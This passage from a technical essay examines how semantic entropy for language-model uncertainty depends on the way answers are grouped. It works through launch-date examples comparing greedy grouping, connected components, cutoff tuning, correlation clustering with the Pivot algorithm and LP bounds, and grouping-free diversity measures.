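| The judge compares different features | one pair of dates by year, another by anniversary | Put the exact question in the instruction |
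| People disagree about the pair too | "about 60 minutes" and "about 70 minutes" | Compute the entropy for each reasonable grouping |

If most failures fall in the last row, a more accurate judge won't help, because there is no agreed verdict for it to reproduce. Failures in the other rows can be reduced, but some intransitive verdicts will usually remain, and the program that forms the groups has to handle them.

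## Grouping answers one at a time: the effect of order and threshold

Most programs that compute semantic entropy group the answers one at a time. Each new answer joins an existing group or starts its own, and the program never moves it afterwards. Computer scientists call such procedures greedy. The three-answer example showed that a greedy result can depend on which answer comes first. The result can also depend on what the program does with an answer that matches two groups, and on how similar answers must be to count as a match.

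### Ten answers about a launch date

Suppose someone asks a model "When did it launch?" ten times and gets these answers:

- A: "1 October 1998", five times
- B: "1998", twice
- C: "12 March 1998", three times

The judge applies the relaxed rule without error, so B matches both full dates, A and C, which don't match each other. If an A comes first, it represents the first group, and every later A and B joins it. The first C starts a second group, which the other two Cs join. If a C comes first, the Bs join the Cs instead. If a B comes first, every other answer matches it, so there is only one group.

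| First answer | Chance in a random order | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 7 and 3 | 0.611 |
| C | 30% | 5 and 5 | 0.693 |
| B | 20% | 10 | 0 |

Strict two-way entailment would keep all three answers apart and give 1.030, which the relaxed rule never produces in any order.

When a B comes first, the program cannot detect the problem, because the 36 pairs it skips include all fifteen pairs of contradictory answers.

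Taking more samples doesn't remove the effect of order. Suppose the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. In a sample of ten thousand answers, the share of each answer would be very close to its probability, but the first answer would still be B, "1998", one time in five. The score would be near 0.611, 0.693 or 0, depending on which answer came first, and its standard deviation would stay at about 0.26 however large the sample. So the law of large numbers, which Farquhar and colleagues cite for the discrete version, doesn't guarantee that the score from a greedy grouping converges when the judge's verdicts are intransitive.

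*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes the same pattern in a rule for comparing dates. The rule treats a missing month or day as a wildcard, so "2000" is compatible with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which are not compatible with each other. Chejarla groups samples greedily in the order the model produced them and acknowledges that the entropy can depend on this order. None of the paper's tasks has a date as its answer, so its experiments don't show how often the problem occurs.

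### When an answer matches two groups

A "1998" that arrives after both full dates matches two representatives, and the pseudocode that Kuhn and colleagues published has no clear rule for where to put it. The loop compares the new answer with the first member of every group and adds it wherever they match, with no instruction to stop. Both "1998" answers could then end up in both groups, which would hold seven and five of the ten answers, and their shares would add up to 1.2.

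As written, the loop also gives every answer its own group, even after a match. The comment beside the line that creates the group reads "Semantically distinct, gets own class", so Kuhn and colleagues presumably meant that line only for answers that match no existing group.

Released software defines the grouping rule more precisely. LM-Polygraph's `lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_classes` module goes through the groups in the order it created them, compares the new answer with each group's first member, and stops at the first match. Chejarla specifies the same rule.

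A program could instead put the answer in the newest matching group, merge all the groups it matches, or require the answer to match every member of a group, not just the representative. The table gives the probability of each entropy value when the ten answers arrive in random order.

| Rule | 0 | 0.611 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the oldest matching group | 20% | 50% | – | 30% |
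| Join the newest matching group | 20% | 26.4% | 22.1% | 31.4% |
| Merge matching groups, comparing only with representatives | 93.6% | 5% | – | 1.4% |
| Merge matching groups, comparing with every answer | 100% | – | – | – |
| Join the oldest group in which every member matches | – | 62.5% | – | 37.5% |

Joining the newest matching group can put identical answers in different groups. This happens when one "1998" arrives while only the October group exists and the other arrives after the March group has started, which produces the 0.673 in the table. Joining the oldest matching group can't separate identical answers if the judge is consistent, because the second copy fails to match the same older groups as the first and then joins the same group. This is a good reason to prefer the oldest group, though it doesn't address the choice of starting answer.

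The result of merging also depends on order if the program compares new answers only with representatives, even when a merged group keeps the representatives of both its parts. If an A comes first and both Bs arrive before any C, the Bs join the A group. The program then compares the first C only with A, and later Cs only with A and the first C, so it misses the match between B and C.

Requiring a match with every member avoids the false 0, because no group can contain both dates. It needs more comparisons, and the Bs still end up grouped with whichever date arrives first. This seems the best of the five rules for a system meant to catch a model that contradicts itself, because its two possible values are close together and neither hides the contradiction.

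### Merging by connected components

Comparing every pair of answers and grouping all those linked by a chain of matches removes the effect of order. Mathematicians call these groups connected components.

*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) uses this method to detect errors by models that answer questions about medical images. It compares answers using either an NLI classifier with two-way entailment or an encoder with a cutoff.

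The drawback, as with "France" and the three cities, is that one vague answer can put contradictory answers in the same group. Without the two Bs, the eight full dates in the launch sample form groups of five and three, with an entropy of 0.662. Adding a single "1998" merges the two groups and reduces the entropy to 0. The added answer doesn't support one date over the other, so it gives no reason to think the model has become certain.

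A larger sample makes this collapse more likely, because it is more likely to include a connecting answer. If the model outputs "1998" with probability 0.01, that answer appears in about 10% of samples of ten answers and 63% of samples of a hundred. Gautam and colleagues group up to 61 answers at once: one baseline answer, 30 to the original image and 30 to distorted copies of it.

Mistakes by the judge can have the same effect. Suppose ten answers have two meanings, five answers each, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly matching any pair that differs in meaning, independently of the other pairs. There are 25 such pairs, so the chance of at least one wrong match is 22%, and a single wrong match puts all ten answers in one group. In a greedy procedure, a wrong match with a representative usually misplaces only one answer.

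Gautam and colleagues add a filter for contradictions to stop antonyms from merging. A filter that only blocks direct matches between contradictory answers would not change how the launch dates are grouped, because October and March never match directly. Blocking any merger that would put contradictory answers in the same group would keep the two dates apart, but the program would again need some way to choose which one to group with "1998".

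LM-Polygraph forms semantic classes greedily but counts distinct meanings by connected components. Someone who reports both the number of meanings and the semantic entropy from this library may therefore be describing two different groupings of the same answers.

### How the cutoff changes the groups

In the launch-date example, each pair of answers comes with a yes-or-no verdict, but many judges need a cutoff to produce one. Even an NLI classifier that reports its most probable label in effect applies a cutoff, since it labels a pair as entailment when the probabilities are 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction.

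Suppose five paraphrases, numbered 1 to 5, form a chain. Neighbors have a similarity of 0.9, and each further step lowers it by 0.1, so 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.8, and 1 and 5 have 0.6. "About 60 minutes", "about 70 minutes" and so on up to "about 100 minutes" would fit this pattern if similarity fell by 0.01 per minute of difference.

With a cutoff of 0.85, only neighbors match. If the program takes the paraphrases in order, 2 joins 1. Paraphrase 3 doesn't match 1, so it starts a new group, which 4 joins. Paraphrase 5 doesn't match 1 or 3, so it forms its own group. If the program starts in the middle, 2 and 4 both join 3, and 1 and 5 each form their own group. The table gives the entropy for several cutoffs and starting points.

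| Cutoff | Greedy, in order from 1 | Greedy, starting with 2 | Greedy, starting with 3 | Connected components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| 0.85 | 1.055 | 0.673 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.673 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods agree only when no answers match or all of them do. With a cutoff of 0.85 and the answers in random order, the greedy score is 0.673 with probability 53%, 1.055 with probability 27% and 0.950 with probability 20%. If the five paraphrases mean the same thing, all three values are too high.

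Connected components give one value at each cutoff, but that value is very sensitive to the cutoff. When the cutoff drops from just above 0.9 to just below it, the five paraphrases go from all separate to all merged, and the entropy falls from 1.609, the highest possible for five answers, to 0. The greedy scores fall more gradually, but they depend on order at every cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9.

### Tuning the cutoff

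A common way to choose the cutoff is to try many values and keep the one that best predicts errors. Gautam and colleagues run 20 trials between 0.8 and 0.99 and keep the value with the highest AUROC. They choose it on a validation set and keep it fixed for the test, so the test answers don't influence the choice. But in the five-paraphrase chain, cutoffs within that range can produce either the maximum entropy or 0.

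Tuning didn't reliably improve error detection either. For Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy with the tuned encoder had an AUROC of 0.686 on one set of radiology questions, compared with 0.755 for an untuned NLI judge. On a set of endoscopy questions with very short answers, the tuned encoder had the higher AUROC, 0.781 compared with 0.742.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) groups answers with K-Medoids, which chooses a few actual answers as centers so that the other answers lie close to them. The method repeats this for different numbers of groups, rather than placing answers one at a time. One setting limits how spread out a group may be, and another determines when adding another group stops being worthwhile. For each pair of model and dataset, Raveendran and colleagues try 450 combinations of these settings and keep the one with the highest average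 AUROC in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the settings on data held back from tuning.

The selected limit on spread tended to be stricter for Falcon-7B-Instruct than for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so the same two sentences could count as one meaning when LLaMA writes them and as two when Falcon does. A limit that varies by model may help predict errors, but it is hard to defend as a claim about what the sentences mean. The method also considers only groupings with at least two groups, unless all the vectors are practically identical. Ten differently worded versions of one answer would therefore normally get an entropy above 0.

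Tuning to AUROC can favor a cutoff that ignores meaning. Suppose a model words its correct answers identically every time, but when it is wrong, it repeats one false claim in ten different wordings. If the cutoff is so strict that only identical strings match, the entropy is 0 for the correct answers and 2.30 for the wrong ones, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1. Grouping correctly by meaning gives an entropy of 0 for both and an AUROC of 0.5. Tuning would therefore select the strict cutoff, and the resulting score would measure variation in wording, which semantic entropy is supposed to exclude. A similar effect may partly explain why Hoche and colleagues found better error detection at higher cutoffs, though their results don't establish it.

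None of this is an objection to tuning the cutoff if the aim is only to rank answers by their risk of error. But measuring how many different meanings a model's answers express requires a cutoff based on judgments of meaning, such as pairs of answers that people have labeled. The best cutoff still depends on the grouping method. Connected components need a stricter cutoff than a greedy procedure, because one wrong match can merge two whole groups.

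Checking how much the order and cutoff matter also takes little computation. Once the program has saved the similarity scores for all 45 pairs, it can regroup the answers at many cutoffs and in many orders without running the judge again. An uncertainty score that stays near 0.6 throughout is more trustworthy than one that moves between 0 and 1.6.

### An experiment with shuffled answers

Bouchard and colleagues ran the shuffling test that the 2023 paper lacked, using their entropy over groups of equivalent programs. They tested programs from Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o-mini on 100 Python problems and 100 SQL problems. For each problem, they shuffled the ten sampled programs ten times and recalculated the entropy, a score based on the number of groups, and the equivalence rate. The equivalence rate is the share of samples that the judge matches with the model's original answer.

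Bouchard and colleagues report that the correlation between any two runs exceeded 0.82 in all twelve combinations of score, language and model, and 0.94 in ten of them. However, three of the minimums in their table are below 0.94 (0.83, 0.88 and 0.91). They conclude that the greedy procedure is not sensitive to order.

The equivalence rate is a useful control because it doesn't involve groups. Shuffling can't affect it, so any change between runs must come from the judge giving different verdicts on the same pair.

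| Programs | Entropy: AUROC range | Entropy: lowest correlation | Equivalence rate: AUROC range | Equivalence rate: lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.71–0.74 | 0.95 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.94 |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 0.80–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.96 |
| Python, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.89–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.91 |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 0.87–0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.98 |

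The entropy varied about as much as the equivalence rate, so much of its variation may be noise from the judge. This supports the view that order had little effect on the overall ranking. Saving one set of verdicts and shuffling only the order in which answers are grouped would fully isolate the effect of order.

A more serious limitation is that the original answer always started the first group, and only the samples changed places. In the launch example, shuffling the samples would never change the entropy, even though it depends heavily on the original answer. Suppose an original answer precedes the ten samples, and each sample joins the oldest group it matches. If the original is "1 October 1998", the groups have eight and three members in every order, and the entropy is always 0.586. The entropy is always 0.689 if the original is "12 March 1998", and always 0 if the original is "1998".

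Starting with the original answer is defensible because Bouchard and colleagues generate it without random sampling, which makes it a less arbitrary choice than whichever sample comes first. But a model whose usual answer is "1998" would then score 0 every time, however much its other answers conflict.

Programs are also a favorable case for this test, because only the judge's errors can make a triple of programs intransitive. The results therefore don't show how often order matters for questions about dates, places and durations.

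Two runs can be highly correlated even if the scores of some prompts change a lot between them. In a set of 100 prompts, for example, 45 might always score 0 and another 45 always score 1.5. The other ten might behave like the launch sample with a random first answer, scoring 0.611, 0.693 or 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected correlation between two runs would be about 0.99, because the 90 stable prompts account for nearly all the variation. Yet each of the other ten would have a 32% chance of scoring 0 in one run and above 0.6 in the other.

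AUROC also hides such changes because it averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, each prompt appears in 2% of the pairs, so a change in its score can move the AUROC by at most 0.02. Each wrong answer has more influence when there are few of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 91% of the full set of Python problems, so a sample of 100 would contain about nine failures, each appearing in about 11% of the pairs. This may explain why the entropy's AUROC varied most in that setting.

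These changes largely average out when a researcher compares methods over thousands of questions, but someone deciding whether to trust one answer sees only one score, from one order. In the imagined set of 100 prompts, about nine of the ten unstable ones would score 0 at least once and more than 0.6 at least once in ten runs.

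## Searching for the best grouping: correlation clustering and its cost

A greedy program's grouping depends on the order of the answers. Another approach is to get a verdict on every pair and then search for the partition that best fits the verdicts. De Clercq and Horsten's method for perceived colors, which counts each added or dropped match as one mistake, amounts to the same search. Computer scientists call it correlation clustering, after a 2004 paper of that name by Nikhil Bansal, Avrim Blum and Shuchi Chawla. *Approximate Dual Separation for the Cluster LP* (García-Soriano and Schohn, 2026) traces early versions of the problem to the 1960s.

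Correlation clustering starts with a set of items and a verdict of "same" or "different" on every pair. It looks for the partition with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is a pair judged the same but separated, or judged different but put together. The number of groups follows from the verdicts, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. If the verdicts are transitive, the connected components of the graph linking items judged the same give a partition with no disagreements, so a search is needed only when the verdicts aren't transitive.

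Correlation clustering is much less fragile than merging by connected components. In the earlier case of ten answers split evenly between two meanings, one wrong match was enough for connected components to merge everything. Merging contradicts the other 24 verdicts on pairs of answers with different meanings, while keeping the meanings apart contradicts only the wrong match. Correlation clustering therefore returns the right partition and an entropy of 0.693.

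### Disagreements in the launch-date sample

Of the ten launch dates, five were A ("1 October 1998"), two were B ("1998") and three were C ("12 March 1998"). B matches both full dates, but A and C don't match each other. Only five partitions need checking, because the best partition never separates identical answers. If two identical answers were in different groups, we could take the one with more disagreements with the other eight answers, or either one if they tied, and move it into the other's group. This would add no disagreements and would remove the one between the two.

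| Groups | Verdicts it disagrees with | Disagreements | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C} | B–C | 6 | 0.611 |
| {A} and {B, C} | A–B | 10 | 0.693 |
| {A, B, C} | A–C | 15 | 0 |
| {A}, {B} and {C} | A–B and B–C | 16 | 1.030 |
| {A, C} and {B} | all three | 31 | 0.500 |

Intransitive triples give another way to check that 6 is the minimum. No partition agrees with all three verdicts in such a triple, so each triple forces at least one disagreement. If no two triples in a set share a pair, these disagreements are all different, so the number of triples in the set is a lower bound on the total. *Four Algorithms for Correlation Clustering* (Jafarov, 2020) uses this bound throughout and calls the triples "bad triangles".

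The sample has 30 intransitive triples, one for each choice of an A, a B and a C. Many share pairs, but these six do not: (A1, B1, C1), (A2, B1, C2), (A3, B1, C3), (A2, B2, C1), (A3, B2, C2) and (A1, B2, C3). Every partition disagrees with at least one pair in each of these triples, so it has at least six disagreements. The partition into {A, B} and {C} has exactly six.

Unlike the greedy score, this entropy converges as the sample grows and doesn't depend on the order of the answers. If the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, then {A, B} and {C} is almost certain to be the best partition of a large sample, and the entropy approaches 0.611.

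But "1998" joins the October group only because October is the more common of the two dates. The best partition violates whichever of the three verdicts covers the fewest pairs. If the sample instead had three As, five Bs and two Cs, that would be the verdict separating the contradictory dates. All ten answers would then form one group with 6 disagreements, and the entropy would be 0 even though half the answers named a specific day and those days conflicted.

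A system meant to catch contradictions could forbid such merges. The best partition of that sample would then be {A, B} and {C}, with 10 disagreements. *Optimal Approximation for Constrained Correlation Clustering via Repulsion* (2026) studies this version of the problem, in which some pairs must stay together or apart, and gives a fast algorithm that comes within a factor of about 2 of the best allowed partition.

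### What NP-hardness means for ten answers

Correlation clustering is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of items would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, including many that people have worked on for decades without finding one. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

This claim is about how the work grows in the worst case. It doesn't make the best partition any less definite, and it matters little for small samples. Ten answers have 115,975 possible partitions, which a program can check in about 0.12 seconds at a million per second. Twenty answers have about 5 × 10¹³, which would take the same program more than a year and a half.

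Specialized solvers do far better because they rule out most partitions without examining them. *Multiplicity and Diversity* (Arinik, Figueiredo and Labatut, 2020) describes one that finds a best partition of up to about 80 items in reasonable time, which is enough for the 61 answers that Gautam and colleagues grouped at once. Identical answers also reduce the work. If twenty answers use only six wordings, and the judge treats identical wordings alike, there are only 203 partitions to check.

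The larger cost is usually the judge, because correlation clustering needs a verdict on every pair.

### Greedy grouping is the Pivot algorithm

Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proposed a very simple approximate method for correlation clustering in *Aggregating Inconsistent Information* (2008). Their algorithm, known as Pivot, works as follows:

1. Pick one of the remaining items at random. This is the pivot.
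2. Put it in a group with every remaining item that matches it.
3. Remove the group and repeat until no items remain.

Pivot is the same as greedy grouping with first-answer representatives, provided that the answers are in random order and each joins the oldest group it matches. Pivot can make its random choices by shuffling the answers once and always choosing the earliest one remaining. The first pivot is then the first answer, and it takes all its matches. The next pivot is the earliest answer that doesn't match the first pivot, which is also the answer that starts the second group in greedy grouping. In both procedures, each later answer joins the first pivot it matches, so the groups are identical.

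The greedy loop is still in use, for instance in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), but no paper on semantic entropy seems to have pointed out that it is Pivot. The connection is useful because Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that Pivot, averaged over random orders, produces at most three times as many disagreements as the best partition. This bound counts disagreements over all pairs, including those the greedy loop never compares.

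The proof attributes each of Pivot's disagreements to one intransitive triple. Suppose Pivot makes a disagreement on the pair X and Y when it forms the group around a pivot Z. There are two possibilities:

- X and Y don't match, but both joined Z. Then Z matches both of them.
- X and Y match, but only one of them joined Z. Then Z matches one and not the other.

In both cases, two of the three pairs match and one doesn't, so X, Y and Z are an intransitive triple. Conversely, whenever Pivot picks a member of an intransitive triple while all three are still ungrouped, it makes a disagreement on the pair formed by the other two.

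For each intransitive triple *T*, let *p_T* be the probability that all three members are still ungrouped when one of them becomes a pivot. The expected number of disagreements is then the sum of *p_T* over all the triples. Each member is equally likely to be the pivot, so each pair in *T* becomes a disagreement because of *T* with probability *p_T*/3. A pair can become a disagreement only once, so for any given pair these probabilities add up to at most 1:

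$$\sum_{T\ni XY}\frac{p_T}{3}\le 1$$

Now take a best partition, and let OPT be its number of disagreements. It disagrees with at least one pair in every intransitive triple. If we add up *p_T*/3 over the triples containing each of those disagreements, we therefore count every triple at least once, and each disagreement contributes at most 1:

$$\sum_T \frac{p_T}{3}\;\le\;\sum_{XY\ \text{in disagreement}}\ \sum_{T\ni XY}\frac{p_T}{3}\;\le\;\mathrm{OPT}$$

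Multiplying by three shows that Pivot's expected number of disagreements is at most 3 × OPT.

In the launch-date sample, Pivot makes 6 disagreements if the first pivot is an A, 10 if it is a C and 15 if it is a B. The average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 9, compared with a minimum of 6. Summing *p_T* over the 30 triples also gives 30 × 0.3 = 9. Each *p_T* is 0.3 because a triple's three members are all ungrouped only when the first pivot is chosen, and that pivot is one of them with probability 3/10.

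The factor of 3 can't be improved for Pivot. In Jafarov's example, all *n* items match except for one pair. Putting everything in one group gives one disagreement, and Pivot does this unless it starts with a member of that pair. If it does, it leaves the other member on its own, which gives *n* − 2 disagreements. The average number of disagreements is 3 − 6/*n*, which is 2.4 for ten items and approaches 3 as *n* grows.

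The guarantee depends on taking the answers in random order. Independent samples are already in random order when the model produces them, since every order is equally likely. A program that sorts the answers alphabetically breaks this condition, and so does one that always starts with a particular answer, as Bouchard and colleagues' program does. If that answer belongs to the exceptional pair in Jafarov's example, the program's grouping always has 8 disagreements instead of 1 for ten answers, and 98 instead of 1 for a hundred.

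With all the verdicts available, one can improve on a single greedy run by shuffling the answers several times and keeping the grouping with the fewest disagreements. Each shuffle of the launch dates finds the best partition with probability one half, so all ten shuffles miss it about once in a thousand tries. In *Fully Dynamic Correlation Clustering*, Behnezhad, Charikar and colleagues (2024) instead adjust the groups Pivot produces. They remove some items that match few members of their group and add some outsiders that match nearly all members. They prove a guarantee of 2.997, only slightly better than Pivot's, but they didn't try to optimize it.

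### Better guarantees and the cluster linear program

Most research on correlation clustering has tried to lower this factor. Bansal, Blum and Chawla gave the first fast algorithm with a constant guarantee, though by Jafarov's account the constant was 17,429. Moses Charikar, Venkatesan Guruswami and Anthony Wirth reduced it to 4. Ailon, Charikar and Newman reached 3 with Pivot and 2.5 with a version that uses a linear program. Shuchi Chawla and colleagues lowered it to 2.06 in *Near Optimal LP Rounding Algorithm for Correlation Clustering* (2014).

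These linear programs replace the yes-or-no choice for each pair with a distance from 0 (together) to 1 (apart). The distance from X to Z can't exceed the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. A matching pair adds its distance to the total being minimized, and a non-matching pair adds 1 minus its distance. Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier to solve, and the minimum total is a lower bound on the number of disagreements in any partition. The algorithm then rounds the fractions to produce a partition.

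The earlier example of "France", "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" shows the weakness of this method. "France" matches each city, but no two cities match. The linear program can put "France" at distance ½ from each city and the cities at distance 1 from one another, for a total cost of 1.5, but every partition has at least 2 disagreements. With *n* cities, the program's cost is at most *n*/2, while the best partition has *n* − 1 disagreements, so the ratio approaches 2. We therefore can't prove a factor below 2 for any algorithm by comparing its result only with this program's cost.

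In 2022, Vincent Cohen-Addad, Euiwoong Lee and Alantha Newman used a more elaborate program to get past this barrier, reaching a factor of 1.994. With Shi Li, they lowered it to 1.73 in *Handling Correlated Rounding Error via Preclustering* (2023). Cao, Cohen-Addad and colleagues announced 1.437 in *Understanding the Cluster LP for Correlation Clustering* (2024). The proof had a gap, and the corrected version of October 2025 gives 1.485. The best factor so far is 1.3865, from García-Soriano and Schohn in November 2026.

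The last two results use the cluster linear program, which assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every possible group instead of a distance to every pair of answers. For each answer, the weights of the groups that contain it must add up to 1. A group's penalty is the number of non-matching pairs inside it plus half the number of matches between its members and outsiders, since the outsiders' groups count the other half. If every weight has to be 0 or 1, this is exactly correlation clustering.

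In the three-city example, the cluster program gives the true minimum, which is 2. A grouping that puts "France" with *k* cities and leaves the other cities on their own has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 non-matching pairs inside the group and 3 − *k* broken matches, so the total is 3, 2, 2 or 3 for *k* = 0, 1, 2 or 3. No mixture of these groupings can average less than 2, and grouping cities without "France" only adds to the total.

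The cluster program is difficult to solve because the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 1,023 for ten answers to more than a million for twenty. García-Soriano and Schohn prove that solving it exactly is NP-hard, but they show how to get as close to the solution as one likes in polynomial time. They then round this approximate solution in two ways and keep the better partition. The first method repeatedly draws a group at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and makes a cluster of its members that are still ungrouped. The second picks a random answer as the pivot, draws a group that contains it, and uses the weights to decide which of the remaining answers join.

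The approximation guarantee could still improve somewhat. Cao and colleagues found cases where the best partition has about 4/3 times the cluster program's cost, so rounding this program can't guarantee a factor below about 4/3. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 24/23, or about 1.043, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast randomized algorithms. These limits matter little for someone with ten answers, because an exact search takes little computation.

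### Few disagreements can still mean the wrong entropy

Even an exact search minimizes disagreements, which is the wrong quantity for someone who wants the entropy. In the launch-date sample, putting everything in one group makes 15 disagreements and gives an entropy of 0, while separating all three dates makes 16 and gives an entropy of 1.030. Pivot's guarantee permits an average of up to 18 disagreements on this sample, so it would allow either grouping.

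Maximizing agreements instead of minimizing disagreements leads to the same best partition. Jafarov describes a simple algorithm that puts all the items in one group if most pairs match, and otherwise puts each item in its own group. It always gets at least half as many agreements as the best partition. For the launch dates, it gives one group, which agrees with 30 of the 45 verdicts, compared with 39 for the best partition. But the resulting entropy is always either the lowest possible or the highest.

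Entropy depends on the sizes of the groups, and the same number of wrong pairs can change those sizes by very different amounts. A small share of wrong pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a small error in the entropy, even for large samples. Suppose a model gives ten answers that form five pairs of paraphrases. A partition that separates all ten gets only 5 of the 45 pairs wrong, but the entropy is 2.303 instead of 1.609. With a hundred answers in fifty pairs, the same mistake affects about 1% of the pairs, and the entropy is still too high by 0.693.

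Conversely, a grouping can have many more disagreements than the best one but almost the same entropy. Behnezhad and colleagues consider two groups of equal size joined by a single match. The earlier case of ten answers with two meanings has this structure. If Pivot starts with one of the two answers in that match, it puts the other in the wrong group and makes 8 disagreements instead of 1. The groups then have six and four members instead of five each, so the entropy only falls from 0.693 to 0.673.

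Real groupings show some sign of this. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares automatic groupings with human ones on several measures. In one set of tests, a language-model judge and an NLI judge agreed with people on 0.84 and 0.85 of pairs, respectively. But the language model scored 0.72 and the NLI judge 0.64 on normalized mutual information, which uses entropies to measure how much one grouping reveals about another.

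All these comparisons also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. For the judge that matched answers by length, the best partition agrees with every verdict but gives the wrong entropy.

### When several partitions are best

The best partition may not be unique. If the launch-date sample had four As, two Bs and four Cs, the partitions {A, B}, {C} and {A}, {B, C} would tie at 8 disagreements. This tie doesn't affect the entropy, which is 0.673 for both partitions because each has one group of six and one of four.

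Other ties matter a great deal. Suppose someone asks a model about a product launch and gets four answers: "in Paris in May", "in Paris in June", "in Lyon in May" and "in Lyon in June". The judge treats two answers as equivalent if they share a city or a month, so each answer matches two of the others. There are only fifteen ways to partition four answers, so all of them are easy to check.

| Partition | How many | Disagreements | Entropy (nats) |
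|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two matching pairs | 2 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Three together, one alone | 4 | 3 | 0.562 |
| One matching pair, two alone | 4 | 3 | 1.040 |
| All separate | 1 | 4 | 1.386 |
| One non-matching pair, two alone | 2 | 5 | 1.040 |
| Two non-matching pairs | 1 | 6 | 0.693 |

Three partitions tie for the fewest disagreements. One groups the answers by city, one groups them by month, and one puts them all together. Grouping by city suits the question "Where did it launch?", and grouping by month suits "When did it launch?" Both have an entropy of 0.693, while putting all the answers together gives an entropy of 0, which means no uncertainty. A solver that returns a single best partition could return any of the three, depending on implementation details unrelated to meaning.

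Arinik and colleagues give a larger example of the same kind, in which one group and two groups tie at 18 disagreements. In another of their examples, seven items have 22 best partitions. To see how common ties are, they generated 22,200 artificial sets of 16 to 36 items. They started each set with two, three or four groups of roughly equal size, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The best partition was unique in 45% of the sets that started with two groups, 28% of those with three and 21% of those with four.

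These percentages include sets in which most of the verdicts were wrong. When Arinik and colleagues reversed at most 10% of the verdicts in sets with two groups, the best partition was always unique. At 30%, sets of 16 items had 4.6 best partitions on average and as many as 36. The 10% result suggests that ties should be rare for a fairly accurate judge whose errors are random. But intransitivity that comes from the rule itself isn't random, as the four launch answers show. The experiment also didn't include sets as small as ten items.

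For large sets, it is difficult even to find what the best partitions have in common. *Optimal Approximation for Constrained Correlation Clustering via Repulsion* shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether two items are together in every best partition. But with ten answers, a program can list all the best partitions and report the entropy of each.

Exact ties are rarer when the judge gives each pair a probability *p* of meaning the same, so that separating the pair costs *p* and grouping it costs 1 − *p*. García-Soriano and Schohn's guarantee also holds for this version. Suppose the scores for an intransitive triple are 0.9 for A–B, 0.8 for B–C and 0.15 for A–C. The best partition is {A, B} with {C}, at a cost of 1.05, and the entropy is 0.637. If the A–C score were 0.25, grouping all three would be best, also at a cost of 1.05, and the entropy would be 0. The best partition is unique in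 both cases, but the entropy depends on whether the A–C score is above or below 0.2, even though both scores indicate that A and C probably differ in meaning.

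## Measuring uncertainty without grouping the answers

When verdicts about sameness of meaning are intransitive, any method that groups the answers has to contradict at least one verdict. Some measures avoid this by working directly from the table of verdicts or from graded similarity scores. They don't need the verdicts to be transitive or the answers to be in any order, but they need a comparison for every pair.

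The launch-date sample has five As ("1 October 1998"), two Bs ("1998") and three Cs ("12 March 1998"). B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. The sample is a good test because greedy grouping gave it three different scores.

### Disagreement between random answers

The simplest measure is the chance that two randomly chosen answers don't match. The statistician C. R. Rao studied a general version in 1982 under the name quadratic entropy. Let $p_i$ be the share of answer *i*, and let $z_{ij}$ be the similarity of answers *i* and *j*, which is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, or anything in between if the judge gives graded scores. Then

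$$Q=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,(1-z_{ij})$$

In the launch sample, two answers disagree only if one is an A and the other a C, so *Q* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30. This calculation includes pairs that match an answer with itself. Without them, 15 of the 45 pairs disagree, which gives 0.33, the unbiased estimate of *Q* for the model.

If matching is transitive, *Q* is the chance that two answers fall in different classes, 1 − Σ*p*(*c*)². This differs from semantic entropy, which is 0.693 for two equally likely meanings, where *Q* is 0.5. Semantic entropy can also exceed 1, while *Q* cannot.

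A close relative does reduce to semantic entropy. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed it in 2012 to measure the diversity of ecological communities in which some species resemble each other more than others do:

$$H_Z=-\sum_i p_i\,\ln\Big(\sum_j z_{ij}\,p_j\Big)$$

The inner sum is the chance that a random answer matches answer *i*. In the launch sample it is 0.7 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so the measure is −0.5 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 1 − 0.3 ln 0.5 = 0.386. If matching is transitive, the inner sum is the probability of the class containing *i*, and adding up the terms within each class gives semantic entropy.

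Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, reached almost the same formula from a different direction, methods that estimate entropy from the distances between nearest neighbors. With *n* answers and a similarity score $s_{ij}$ for each pair, their measure is

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\ln\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)$$

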